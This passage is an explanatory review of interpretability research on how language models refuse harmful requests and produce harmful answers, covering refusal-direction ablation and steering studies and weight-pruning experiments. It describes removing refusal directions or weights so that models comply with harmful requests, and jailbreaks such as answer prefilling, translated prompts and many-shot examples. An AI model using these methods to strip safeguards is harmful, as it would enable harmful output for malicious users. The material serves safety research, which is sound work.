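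## Refusing: one direction or several?

Of the four jobs, refusal seems the most likely to use one mechanism for every category of harm, because a model may recognise malware and hate speech partly through different signals and still decline both in nearly the same words. Early evidence suggested that refusal does use a single mechanism.

### The case for one direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they pooled harmful prompts of many kinds and took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this direction from the activations (ablation) made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The harmful test requests covered ten categories, so one direction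 seemed to account for refusal in all of them.

The success of ablating the pooled refusal direction suggests that refusals in different categories have a component in common. Like the general harm direction, a pooled refusal direction would contain something from every category even if the categories shared nothing, but removing it would then probably have had little effect. For example, if refusals in ten categories depended on ten components of equal size, all at right angles to one another, the pooled direction would have a cosine of 1/√10 with each component, and removing it would take away only a tenth of each.

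Arditi and colleagues call their finding an "existence proof." It doesn't show that this direction is the only one, or what the direction represents, which they leave open.

### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means gives one direction per layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead. They started with a random vector and adjusted it in small steps until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones while leaving its answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged.

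They then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction had these properties. They call such a region a concept cone:

> cone = all vectors λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another, and n is the dimension of the cone. A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. The λs can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

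Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing each in turn. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect, particularly in small models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. The limit of five is therefore how far the search got before the results became poor, not a count of separate mechanisms.

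### Why right angles are not enough

The directions that span a cone are at right angles to each other, but they could still influence one another in later layers, as Park and colleagues' category residuals do. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with a refusal direction at right angles to the usual mean-difference direction. Removing either direction made later activations line up less with the other.

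They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer considered:

> cos(activations, r) stays the same when v is removed
>
> cos(activations, v) stays the same when r is removed

Unlike orthogonality at one layer, this condition also accounts for what later layers do, because any influence of one direction on the other would change the cosine there.

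The search still found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, although each was less effective than the ones before it. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them together suppressed refusal further, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the mean-difference direction. Removing several mean-difference directions from different layers had no such added effect. This is good evidence that the independent directions capture different parts of the process. A suitably altered prompt could also reduce how strongly the model expressed one of them, so they are not just artefacts of editing activations.

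However, the condition concerns how strongly the model represents each direction, and two independent directions could still contribute to the same final decision to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

The search used a mixed set of harmful prompts and rewarded directions that worked on all of them, so the cones don't divide refusals by subject either. A model could have five refusal directions, each of which works for malware, hate speech and every other category.

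### More directions in newer models

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that one direction is sometimes far from enough. The experiments mostly used Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models that write out a long deliberation before answering. Winninger trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between harmful and harmless activations, then extracted the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. The prompts were 720 matched pairs, such as a request for a plan to hack a government database and a request for a plan to secure it.

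After Winninger removed the mean-difference direction, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of harmful requests and the 4-billion-parameter model to 51 per cent. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models did so for only 7 and 6 per cent. With the new method, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of harmful requests after one direction was removed, 62 per cent after three and 73 per cent after five. Removing up to ten random directions did not change refusal in the two larger models.

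Size can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was enough in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Reasoning or newer safety training may matter more. Even five directions brought the 14-billion-parameter model only to 19 per cent, so this method may have missed much of what refusal depends on in that model.

It is also unclear whether the additional directions represent refusal. Winninger added each direction to the 8-billion-parameter model's activations for harmless prompts. The main direction produced refusals. The second did so for some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. The classifier had learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so some of these directions may help the model recognise harm without making it refuse.

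For comparison, Winninger also grouped harmful prompts by topic and computed a direction for each group. In the 4-billion-parameter model, using five of these directions instead of one raised the share of harmful answers from 45 to 91 per cent. Five directions from the classifier, which had no topic labels, did just as well (92 per cent), so the increase may not reflect specialisation by topic.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

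Computing a refusal direction for each kind of request tests for specialisation more directly. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, using 11 sets of prompts from four datasets. Six sets concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. Four contain requests that a model can't properly fulfil, because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability it lacks or treat it as a person. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations just before the answer begins for 32 refused prompts and for 32 harmless ones.

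In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between refusal directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling error can't explain such low values, because directions from different samples of the same category had cosines above 0.95. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal correspond to distinct directions.

For the question of whether *harms* share a refusal mechanism, that typical figure is misleading, since many of the pairs compare a harmful request with a merely impossible one. Averages of their published cosines, leaving out XSTest, separate the two:

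| Pairs of refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Within the six safety and policy sets | 0.77 |
| Within the four sets of unfulfillable requests | 0.64 |
| Between the two groups | 0.47 |

Gemma's refusal directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine similarity of 0.92. The model appears to refuse these two kinds of request in almost the same way, and to refuse an incomplete question rather differently.

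The choice of baseline probably inflates some of these figures. Ten of the 11 sets use harmless prompts from one dataset, WildGuardMix, and nine of those ten take their refused prompts from a different dataset. The directions for those nine may therefore share a component that only reflects differences in style between datasets. The tenth set takes both its harmful and its harmless prompts from WildGuardMix. Its direction has cosines of 0.51 to 0.73 with the four sets from SorryBench, another dataset, whereas those four average 0.81 with one another. This gap is consistent with the datasets contributing to the similarity, although the harmful prompts also differ in content.

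### What steering changes

Joad and colleagues next added each direction to the activations and measured how often the models refused 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless ones. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of both kinds of prompt, whichever direction they used. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals to only 65 to 70 per cent in Llama and had no clear effect in Qwen. None of the directions made the models better at telling which requests to refuse.

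All eleven directions push Gemma towards refusing, but some do so more strongly than others. At a moderate strength, the four directions for unfulfillable requests made it refuse 38 to 40 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 56 to 82 per cent for the other seven. This difference can't be seen when the model refuses nearly every prompt.

The directions also change how the model refuses. Joad and colleagues asked it for advice on stealing money from an old lady. When they applied the direction for incomplete requests, the model replied that it didn't understand. When they applied the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it explained that it was an AI without feelings. In Gemma, the four directions for unfulfillable requests mostly produced refusals that cited confusion or inability, while the other seven mostly produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. The pattern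 was weaker in Llama. The directions for hate speech, crime and professional advice all led mainly to safety refusals, so even these differences in style provide little evidence of differences between harms.

### What ablation removes

Ablation produced less uniform results than steering. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction and counted how many refusals disappeared across prompts from all 11 sets. They report that directions from single categories transferred poorly, while ablating a direction from a mixture of all categories eliminated 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 70 per cent in Llama and 81 per cent in Gemma. They take this as evidence of a shared core.

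The appendix doesn't support that description of the mixed direction. It attributes the 87 per cent in Qwen to a direction built only from WildGuardMix prompts. The Llama and Gemma figures do come from prompts drawn across the categories, but they are the best of five attempts with a more selective sampling method. Equal sampling from all 11 categories did much less well:

| Share of refusals removed (%) | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
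|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 single-category directions | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Best single-category direction | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Equal mixture, mean of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Figure reported for the mixture | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The equal mixture still does better than a typical single category in all three models, but it clearly beats the best category only in Gemma. In Qwen, the mixture's five samples ranged from 17 to 64 per cent.

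Something other than mixing may explain the improvement. The direction that produced the 87 per cent figure and the single-category safety direction, which removed 12.5 per cent in Qwen, both use WildGuardMix prompts, so the selection of prompts must matter a great deal. The mixed and single-category directions also used different selections of harmless prompts. An experiment that changed only the variety of the refused prompts would show how much mixing contributes.

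"Poor transfer" is also a doubtful description of the single-category results. The test prompts came from all 11 sets, so a direction that removed every refusal in its own category and none elsewhere would have removed about 9 per cent on average. In Gemma, ten of the 11 directions removed 4 per cent or less. These ten apparently failed even in their own categories, so their results can't show whether refusals in other categories depend on the same parts of the model.

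In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction and tested each set of prompts separately. Gemma then refused none of the prompts about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, and 6 per cent of those asking for professional advice, but it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of the unfulfillable requests. This is very unlikely to be the safety direction from the single-category tests, whose removal eliminated under 2 per cent of Gemma's refusals, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Whatever its origin, a single direction was necessary for nearly all refusals in several harm categories, but for only some of the refusals that didn't involve harm.

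### A shared core of features

To explain why distinct directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. For each set of prompts, they ranked features by how much more often each was active before a correct refusal than before a correct answer to a harmless request.

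They describe a core of features common to all 11 sets and a tail of features specific to certain subjects or styles, including ridicule and harassment, instructions for crimes, and requests to transcribe audio. On this account, the refusal directions are different mixtures of largely the same features. For any set, adding the average of ten top-ranked features mostly raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, as adding the full directions had. Random features had much weaker effects.

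The reported size of the core can't be right. Joad and colleagues listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each of 11 sets and report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. But some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features, and the core can't be larger than the overlap between any two lists. Even an overlap of 731 is about 12 times what chance would give for two lists.

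Lists of 1,000 features may also be too long for their overlap to be informative. The autoencoder used in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), which comes from the same collection, activates only about 91 features at a time. Many of the 1,000 may therefore almost never be active before an answer. If the ranking method broke ties among these features in the same order each time, the same ones would fill out each list and inflate the overlap.

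The features in the core are also hard to interpret. A language model labelled one feature as concerning missing input when given examples from all the datasets, but labelled the same feature as concerning malware and the exposure of personal information when given only crime prompts. Such a feature could represent something general about requests that should be refused, or it could respond to several unrelated things.

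### Refusing harm and refusing to talk about itself

Khindkar and Povarova carried out a smaller but more selective test. They compared Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. For each kind of prompt, they used a linear classifier to find a direction that separated it from ordinary questions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. A single refusal direction, computed as in Arditi and colleagues' work, had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the harm direction and 0.24 with the self-reference direction.

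Khindkar and Povarova interpret the single direction as a mixture of components for different kinds of refusal. The cosines only weakly support this. They computed the single direction and the harm direction from the same harmful and ordinary prompts, but used means for the first and a classifier for the second, so the 0.68 partly measures the difference between the two methods. Also, with ten prompts per group, many directions can separate the groups perfectly, and the classifier finds only one of them.

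Their ablations are better evidence. They switched off the 250 autoencoder features most closely associated with each kind of prompt:

| Features switched off | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Switching off random features had no effect. The results look like a double dissociation, though the half involving questions about Gemma itself is weaker than the percentages suggest. The refusal rates come from a program that looks for typical phrases. When a language model judged the answers instead, most of the lost refusals about Gemma itself had become deflections, which change the subject without revealing anything. Gemma became significantly more compliant only with harmful requests. The exact figures are uncertain because each category had at most 20 test prompts. In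 a late layer, switching off the harm features also made Gemma reveal more about itself, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal partly converge.

Adding a harm direction to Gemma's activations on questions about itself changed how it worded its refusals. It still refused more than 80 per cent of the time, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. When asked for its safety guidelines, it now said it could not provide information that could hurt people. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. As in Joad and colleagues' experiments, a direction can influence the stated reason for a refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

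### Why steering can look one-dimensional

Adding a direction is a much less demanding test than removing one. Let c be a refusal component that all categories share, and r the refusal direction for one category, both of length 1 and with a cosine of 0.5. Then:

> adding 2r moves the activations along c by 2 × 0.5 = 1, as far as adding c itself
>
> removing r from c leaves 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 of c in place

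Many different directions can therefore produce the same refusals when added at high enough strength, while removing any one of them leaves most of the shared component intact. A score that records only whether the model refused misses the remaining differences, because it counts an expression of confusion the same as a moral objection. This is probably why Joad and colleagues' directions look interchangeable in one experiment and so different in the other. The geometry doesn't explain everything, though. The hate speech and crime directions in Gemma are nearly parallel, yet removing the first eliminated 0.4 per cent of refusals and removing the second eliminated 14.1 per cent.

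For harmful requests alone, the evidence favours a large shared component of refusal, along with other directions whose role is less clear. Refusal seems to vary less across kinds of harm than the recognition of harm does, as Zhao and colleagues also found.

A model can have a single refusal signal for different harms and still represent those harms differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) computes one refusal score from the activations at the last token of a prompt, and a linear classifier could also identify ten harm categories from the same activations. Its AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. The average AUROC was already 0.903 at the first layer, so much of this information may just be the prompt's topic.

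Harms that a model refuses in the same way may have nothing else in common. In Gemma, the direction computed from requests beyond the model's abilities, such as transcribing a recording, also increased refusals of harmful requests. A request to transcribe audio and a request for malware may share nothing except that the model refuses both, and the same could be true of requests for malware and hate speech.

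## Producing harmful answers: what weight pruning shows across categories

Pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues are the main evidence that producing harmful answers does not need separate parts of the model for each category. Of the four jobs, production seems the most likely to need them, because a hateful speech and a working virus differ much more than two refusals do.

### Scoring a weight

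They began with examples of the behaviour. For each model, they took 412 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and collected answers from a jailbroken copy of the same model. The loss on an answer measures how unlikely the model is to produce it:

> loss = −log p(answer | request)

They then gave every weight W in the attention and MLP modules a score, averaged over all the answers:

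> score = W × ∂loss/∂W

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. Its score is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the loss should change by −0.5 × −0.2 = +0.1. That makes the harmful answer about 10 per cent less likely, so the weight counts as supporting the answer. Hardly any real weight has so large an effect alone. If the gradient were +0.2 instead, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the answer more likely.

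This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the loss changes linearly as a weight shrinks and that all the other weights stay in place, which they don't when the researchers delete thousands at once. But one forward and one backward pass are enough to score every weight on an answer, whereas deleting the weights of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take eight billion experiments. The estimate only has to identify candidates, which the researchers then test by deleting them.

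Keeping the sign of the score matters because it separates weights that support harmful answers from weights that suppress them. Engineers developed pruning mainly to make networks smaller, and for that they usually discard the sign because they only need to know which weights have a large effect. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the suppressing weights, the models became more harmful.

They also found that the scores worked much better on plain text than on text in the chat format these models normally use. They suspect that its markers cause the scores to highlight weights that process the format itself.

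### Protecting ordinary abilities

Many of the weights that support a harmful answer will support any answer, because they help with things like grammar. To avoid deleting those, Orgad and colleagues scored all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers from Alpaca. This time they ignored the sign, so as to protect every weight with a large effect in either direction. They pruned only the difference between the two lists:

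> pruned weights = top q of the harmful scores, minus any in the top p of the harmless scores

The resulting set contains only 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's weights. The lower figure is 40,000 weights in a model with eight billion. In a talk about the work, Orgad (2026) said that most of the model's matrices contain about a hundred of these weights or fewer, though each matrix can have 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns.

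For Llama, the protection step removed at least three-quarters of the candidate weights. The candidates were 0.004 per cent of the model's weights (q), or about 320,000, and the protected list was 0.07 per cent (p), or about 5.6 million. At most 80,000 weights were left to prune, so the other candidates must have been on the protected list. By chance, fewer than one in a thousand candidates would have been on it. Most of the weights that matter most for Llama's harmful answers therefore also matter for its harmless ones, and the pruning results concern only the remainder.

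To choose p and q, Orgad and colleagues tried many combinations on 100 further AdvBench prompts. Among the settings that brought the StrongREJECT score below 0.1, they chose the one with the best accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions. A search like this can show that a fairly clean separation between harmful and ordinary abilities exists. It's less suitable for comparing models, and the researchers warn against reading much into differences in how far the scores fell.

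### What the pruned models can still do

The main test used three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and 150 prompts from another dataset, HEx-PHI. The prompts covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. The researchers used jailbreaks to get past the models' refusals.

Pruning worked very well against most jailbreaks. For one that begins the model's answer for it, pruning reduced the average StrongREJECT score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to almost zero in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Another jailbreak translated the requests into various languages and added an instruction meant to get round the safeguards. It raised the three unpruned models' scores to between 0.15 and 0.34, but all three pruned models scored 0.002 or less.

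Pruning reduced the models' ordinary abilities modestly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68 to 64 per cent in Llama and from 69 to 65 per cent in the smaller Qwen. Average accuracy on a set of standard language benchmarks fell by five points in Llama and four in Qwen. The trivia answers remained about as coherent as before.

The pruned models refused harmful requests when they could, rather than writing safe alternatives. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the text was often incoherent. Llama's response to a request about identity theft contained a garbled phrase about a "not safe, legal, and healthy topic", and the smaller Qwen repeated a single letter when asked about poisoning someone's drink. According to Orgad, the smaller Qwen produces gibberish only on harmful requests, while the larger Qwen stays more coherent and so gets somewhat higher harmfulness scores. A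 low score can therefore mean that a model can no longer answer a harmful request coherently. The model has still lost harmful ability, but this doesn't show what the pruned weights had been doing.

### How much survives a stronger attack

The most demanding test removed the models' refusal weights and wrote the start of their answers. Under this attack, the pruned models still scored 0.35, 0.13 and 0.46 on the HEx-PHI prompts. The unpruned Llama scored 0.67, so pruning reduced its score by only about half.

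Orgad and colleagues also ran the combined attack on the AdvBench prompts that they had set aside for choosing p and q. The second row here gives the best result they found at a cost of no more than five percentage points in trivia accuracy:

| StrongREJECT score under the combined attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench prompts, before pruning | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
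| AdvBench prompts, after pruning | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| HEx-PHI prompts, after pruning | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

If the unpruned Qwen models are about as harmful on HEx-PHI as on AdvBench, pruning reduced the HEx-PHI harmfulness score by about 80 per cent in the smaller model but only 30 per cent in the larger.

Pruning was much more effective on prompts from the dataset that had supplied the harmful answers. Part of the gap must come from selection, because the AdvBench figures are the best of many settings and the HEx-PHI figures come from one setting per model. But the gap in the larger Qwen, 0.06 compared with 0.46, seems too big for selection alone to explain. The weights that support answers to one collection of harmful requests probably don't include all those that support answers to another. If every harmful answer depended on the same few weights, the choice of collection would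 matter much less.

Pruning gave mixed results for Llama against a different attack, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With a moderate number of examples, the pruned Llama scored 0.25 and the unpruned one 0.22, a difference within the margin of error. With the largest number, pruning lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.24. Both pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 throughout.

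Orgad and colleagues point out that a damaged model may just repeat harmful text from such a prompt. They used StrongREJECT partly because it scores whether an answer is specific to the request, which should filter out most repeated text. If it does, Llama can write harmful answers without the pruned weights when the prompt contains enough examples to imitate.

### From one category to another

All of these results come from weights identified using a mixture of harms, so they can't show whether the categories share anything. The identified set could contain some weights for malware and others for hate speech.

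Orgad and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with one category at a time, keeping prompts that belonged to both categories out of the pruning data and the test. The matrix of results has gaps because these exclusions left some pairs with fewer than the 50 prompts needed for pruning.

Every testable pair of categories showed substantial transfer in all three models. In Llama, for example, pruning the malware weights made the model worse at producing adult content, hate speech and instructions for physical harm. An explicit story and malicious code share very little subject matter, and the exclusions removed most of that overlap. The result is hard to reconcile with fully separate mechanisms, under which most of these pairs should have shown no effect.

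But transfer can be strong even if the categories share less than half of their parts. Suppose that writing malware and writing hate speech each use ten parts, that they share three of these, and that either one fails if three of its parts are missing. Removing the malware parts then stops hate speech too, although seven of its ten parts remain. The IoU of the two sets would be 3/17, or about 0.18.

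If pruning malware weights reduced hate speech as much as pruning hate speech weights does, that would favour a single mechanism. A smaller reduction would suggest that hate speech also relies on some weights of its own. The study doesn't allow this comparison, because the researchers tested only categories they had excluded from the pruning data.

### Overlap between the category sets

Orgad and colleagues also compared the sets of weights directly, layer by layer. In all three models, the sets for different harm categories overlapped more with each other than with a set found the same way using trivia questions. The overlap with the trivia set was close to zero.

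The overlap between harm categories is more informative than such figures usually are. The researchers had already excluded the weights that matter for ordinary instructions, so the weights that two harm categories still share are unlikely to reflect general writing ability.

But the same step weakens the trivia comparison. If a harmful set contains only weights that ordinary tasks can do without, it will share few weights with a set for answering trivia. The answers also differ in form, because a trivia answer can be a single name, while the harmful answers were often guides with numbered steps. Harmless guides of similar length, such as how to repair a bicycle or apply for a visa, would be a better control. If the harmful sets also had near-zero overlap with the set for those guides, it would be much clearer that harm is what the category sets have in common.

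### Three controls

In the first control, pruning a matched set of random weights changed neither harmful answers nor ordinary abilities. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because most individual weights in a model of this size make no noticeable difference.

In a stricter control, the researchers kept the top-ranked harmful weights and pruned the next-ranked group. This also reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top group did. The difference was small under weaker attacks, larger when the researchers also disabled refusal, and larger in the Qwen models than in Llama. In Llama, pruning the second group also damaged instruction-following more than pruning the top group did.

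So the ranking does find the weights that matter most, but importance declines gradually below the cutoff. The figure of 0.0005 per cent is the share of weights the researchers needed to delete for a large effect, and it shouldn't be read as the total share that supports harmful answers.

As a third control, Orgad and colleagues tested whether the method would isolate any ability it was applied to. They applied the same procedure to factual recall, using the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions. Factual recall did not separate cleanly from harmful generation. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion in all three models.

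This shows that the procedure doesn't find a separable set of weights for every ability it is given. But factual recall is unusually broad, and harmful answers need facts too. Writing harmful answers may be separable because it is narrower, and other narrow behaviours, such as writing poems or giving legal advice, might be separable too. Orgad and colleagues say that other abilities may well be prunable in the same way, and Orgad also said so in the talk.

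### One mechanism or a common core?

Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary for harmful answers. Even that is only partly true, because Llama and the larger Qwen could still produce some harmful answers under the combined attack after pruning. Those answers might depend on weights specific to each category, on shared weights below the cutoff, or on the general-purpose weights that the researchers protected. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

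The pruned weights are also spread across many layers, which fits poorly with a single mechanism. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning only the weights in a short run of consecutive layers would reproduce the full effect. In Llama, they needed 16 of the 32 layers. The best run of eight layers left the score at 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. In the Qwen models, even half of the layers weren't enough. They conclude that pruning does not cut one step in a pathway, since pruning a few layers would then have been enough.

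The titles of successive versions have become more cautious. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML list the work as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, respectively. The revised version drops "unified" and describes the mechanism as shared across harm types. It also replaces "content" with "responses", which is more accurate because every test begins with a harmful request.

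"Shared" is the better word because the transfer between categories and the overlap of the weight sets are good evidence for a common core that matters for all five kinds of harm. Neither result shows that harmful answers depend mostly on this core, and the scores under the combined attack suggest that in two of the three models they don't.

### Harm, or answering what the model usually refuses

The function of the common core is less clear. The five categories are all harmful, but developers also train models to refuse all of them. The pruned weights might therefore support something like answering despite a tendency to refuse, whatever the request is about. A listener at Orgad's talk raised a version of this, asking whether the weights help the model answer the user's question or finish an answer once it has begun.

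The scoring method doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. When a model is likely to refuse a request, a refusal and a harmful answer compete for probability. Removing a weight that only suppresses refusals, and has no role in writing about malware or hate speech, would therefore make refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. That weight would get a negative score and end up on the list, and it would also transfer perfectly between categories.

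Several results fit this reading. When Orgad and colleagues wrote the opening words of Llama's answers, pruning raised the share containing a refusal or a warning from 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. Across models and settings, larger falls in harmfulness tended to go with larger increases in refusal (a correlation of 0.66). Pruning also made the models more reluctant to answer harmless questions about money, where they have learned to refuse some requests. Orgad suspects that refusal training brought the different harms together in shared weights.

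The strongest evidence that the pruned weights do more than hold refusal back is that pruning still reduced harmfulness after the researchers had removed the refusal weights. In the smaller Qwen, pruning lowered the harmfulness score to 0.13, often by making the model produce gibberish, which is neither refusal nor compliance. But the researchers hadn't removed refusal completely. Orgad said that the team couldn't remove more of it without ruining the models, and that some pruned models still drifted into long, repetitive refusals. It is therefore uncertain how much of the common core concerns harm and how much concerns refusal, and the proportions may differ between models.

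Testing requests that are harmful or refused, but not both, could settle the question. Models refuse some harmless requests, such as questions about their hidden instructions, and answer some harmful ones that their developers never thought to cover. If the shared weights support harmful writing as such, pruning them should damage the answers to these harmful requests but not the answers to the harmless ones, which a jailbreak would be needed to obtain. If the weights support answering what a model has learned to refuse, pruning should have the opposite effect.

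## When shared harmful-response weights appear, and why other searches of the weights disagree

Orgad and colleagues found harmful-response weights, small sets of weights whose pruning sharply reduces harmful answers, in models that had already had alignment training. They suspect that this training made the weights separable from the rest of the model. To test this, they repeated the pruning on base models, checkpoints saved during training, and models of different sizes.

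### The trade-off curve

A single pruned model is weak evidence about separability, because removing enough weights makes almost any model less harmful. Orgad and colleagues therefore pruned each model many times with different cutoffs and plotted its StrongREJECT score against its accuracy on trivia questions. If harmful answers and trivia answers need the same weights, the two scores fall together in a nearly straight line. Harmfulness instead falls steeply while accuracy hardly changes if harmful answers also need some weights that trivia doesn't.

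One number can summarise the curve:

> harmfulness removed at budget b = the largest percentage fall in the StrongREJECT score among all settings that lower trivia accuracy by at most b

A budget of 0.05 allows accuracy to fall by five percentage points, for example from 69 to 64 per cent.

This measure makes pruning look somewhat better than it is, because it takes the best of many settings and the test requests come from the same dataset, AdvBench, as the requests used to find the weights. Pruning also damaged instruction-following more than trivia, so a model can stay within the allowed trivia loss and still have lost more than that limit suggests.

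### Base models and chat models

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Orgad and colleagues gave them the first ten tokens of a jailbroken chat model's answer and let them continue. They tested the chat models in a similar way, and then again with refusal disabled. The table gives the percentage of harmfulness removed at a budget of 0.05:

| Model | Base | Chat | Chat, refusal disabled |
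|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 92.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5 | 96.3 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.3 | 65.5 | 12.2 |

Llama fits the hypothesis well. Pruning removes less than half of the base model's harmfulness and nearly all of the chat model's, and most of that difference remains when refusal is disabled. Mistral's chat model was trained to follow instructions but, according to Orgad and colleagues, had no explicit safety training. Its harmfulness looks fairly separable when the model can refuse, but pruning has almost no effect once refusal is disabled, which suggests that pruning mostly made the model refuse.

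The Qwen base models are hard to explain, since harmful answers are about as separable in them as in their chat versions. Orgad and colleagues note that these base models already refuse or give warnings in 40 to 48 per cent of their answers, and suspect that the pretraining data included some alignment examples. But refusals in a base model aren't enough to make harmful answers separable. An Olmo 3 7B checkpoint from before post-training refused or gave warnings in 45 per cent of answers, yet pruning removed only 46 per cent of its harmfulness.

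These models differ more in how they respond to pruning. In the larger Qwen base model, pruning raised the share of refusals and warnings from 40 to 96 per cent, while in the Olmo checkpoint it lowered the share from 45 to 13 per cent. Refusal could therefore account for most of Qwen's 93 per cent, as it seems to for Mistral's 65.5 per cent. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal only in chat models, so their data can't confirm or rule this out.

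### Following one model through training

Olmo 3 7B allows a closer look, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. At a budget of 0.10, pruning removed these percentages of harmfulness:

| Checkpoint | Refusal intact | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1 | not tested |
| Code, mathematics and general knowledge | 54.7 | not tested |
| Long documents | 77.6 | not tested |
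| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

Separability seems to develop gradually when refusal is intact, and much of it is there before post-training begins. With refusal disabled, there is one large jump, between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. A budget of 0.10 is generous for this model, which answers only about 43 per cent of the trivia questions correctly to begin with, but the jump also appears at 0.05, where the last three figures are 38.5, 83.1 and 72.8 per cent.

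Orgad and colleagues propose that separation develops in two stages. Training first teaches the model to refuse, and pruning can strengthen that refusal. Further training then concentrates something that harmful answers need into a small set of weights, a process they call mechanistic compression. The timing may arise because supervised fine-tuning only gives the model good answers to imitate, whereas preference optimisation can include a harmful answer as the worse of a pair and train the model directly against writing it.

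### Larger models

Orgad and colleagues were better able to separate harmful answers from trivia in larger Qwen2.5 chat models. They could not separate them in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and could do so in the 7-billion-parameter model only with a significant loss of accuracy. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave the best results.

The trend may stop there. With refusal disabled, pruning removed slightly less harmfulness from the 32-billion-parameter model than from the 14-billion-parameter one, and the larger model also kept much more of its harmfulness on the HEx-PHI prompts. Size also can't be the only factor, because Llama and Olmo show clear separation at 8 and 7 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues compared the four sizes without disabling refusal, so the larger models might simply be better at reverting to refusal.

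### Why this is still a correlation

Each stage of Olmo's training changed several things at once, including the data, the training objective and the total amount of training. Preference optimisation also came after supervised fine-tuning, so the jump could come from the accumulated training rather than the method. Comparisons between Llama, Qwen and Mistral are even harder to interpret because the models differ in nearly everything. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of alignment training from that of additional training in general.

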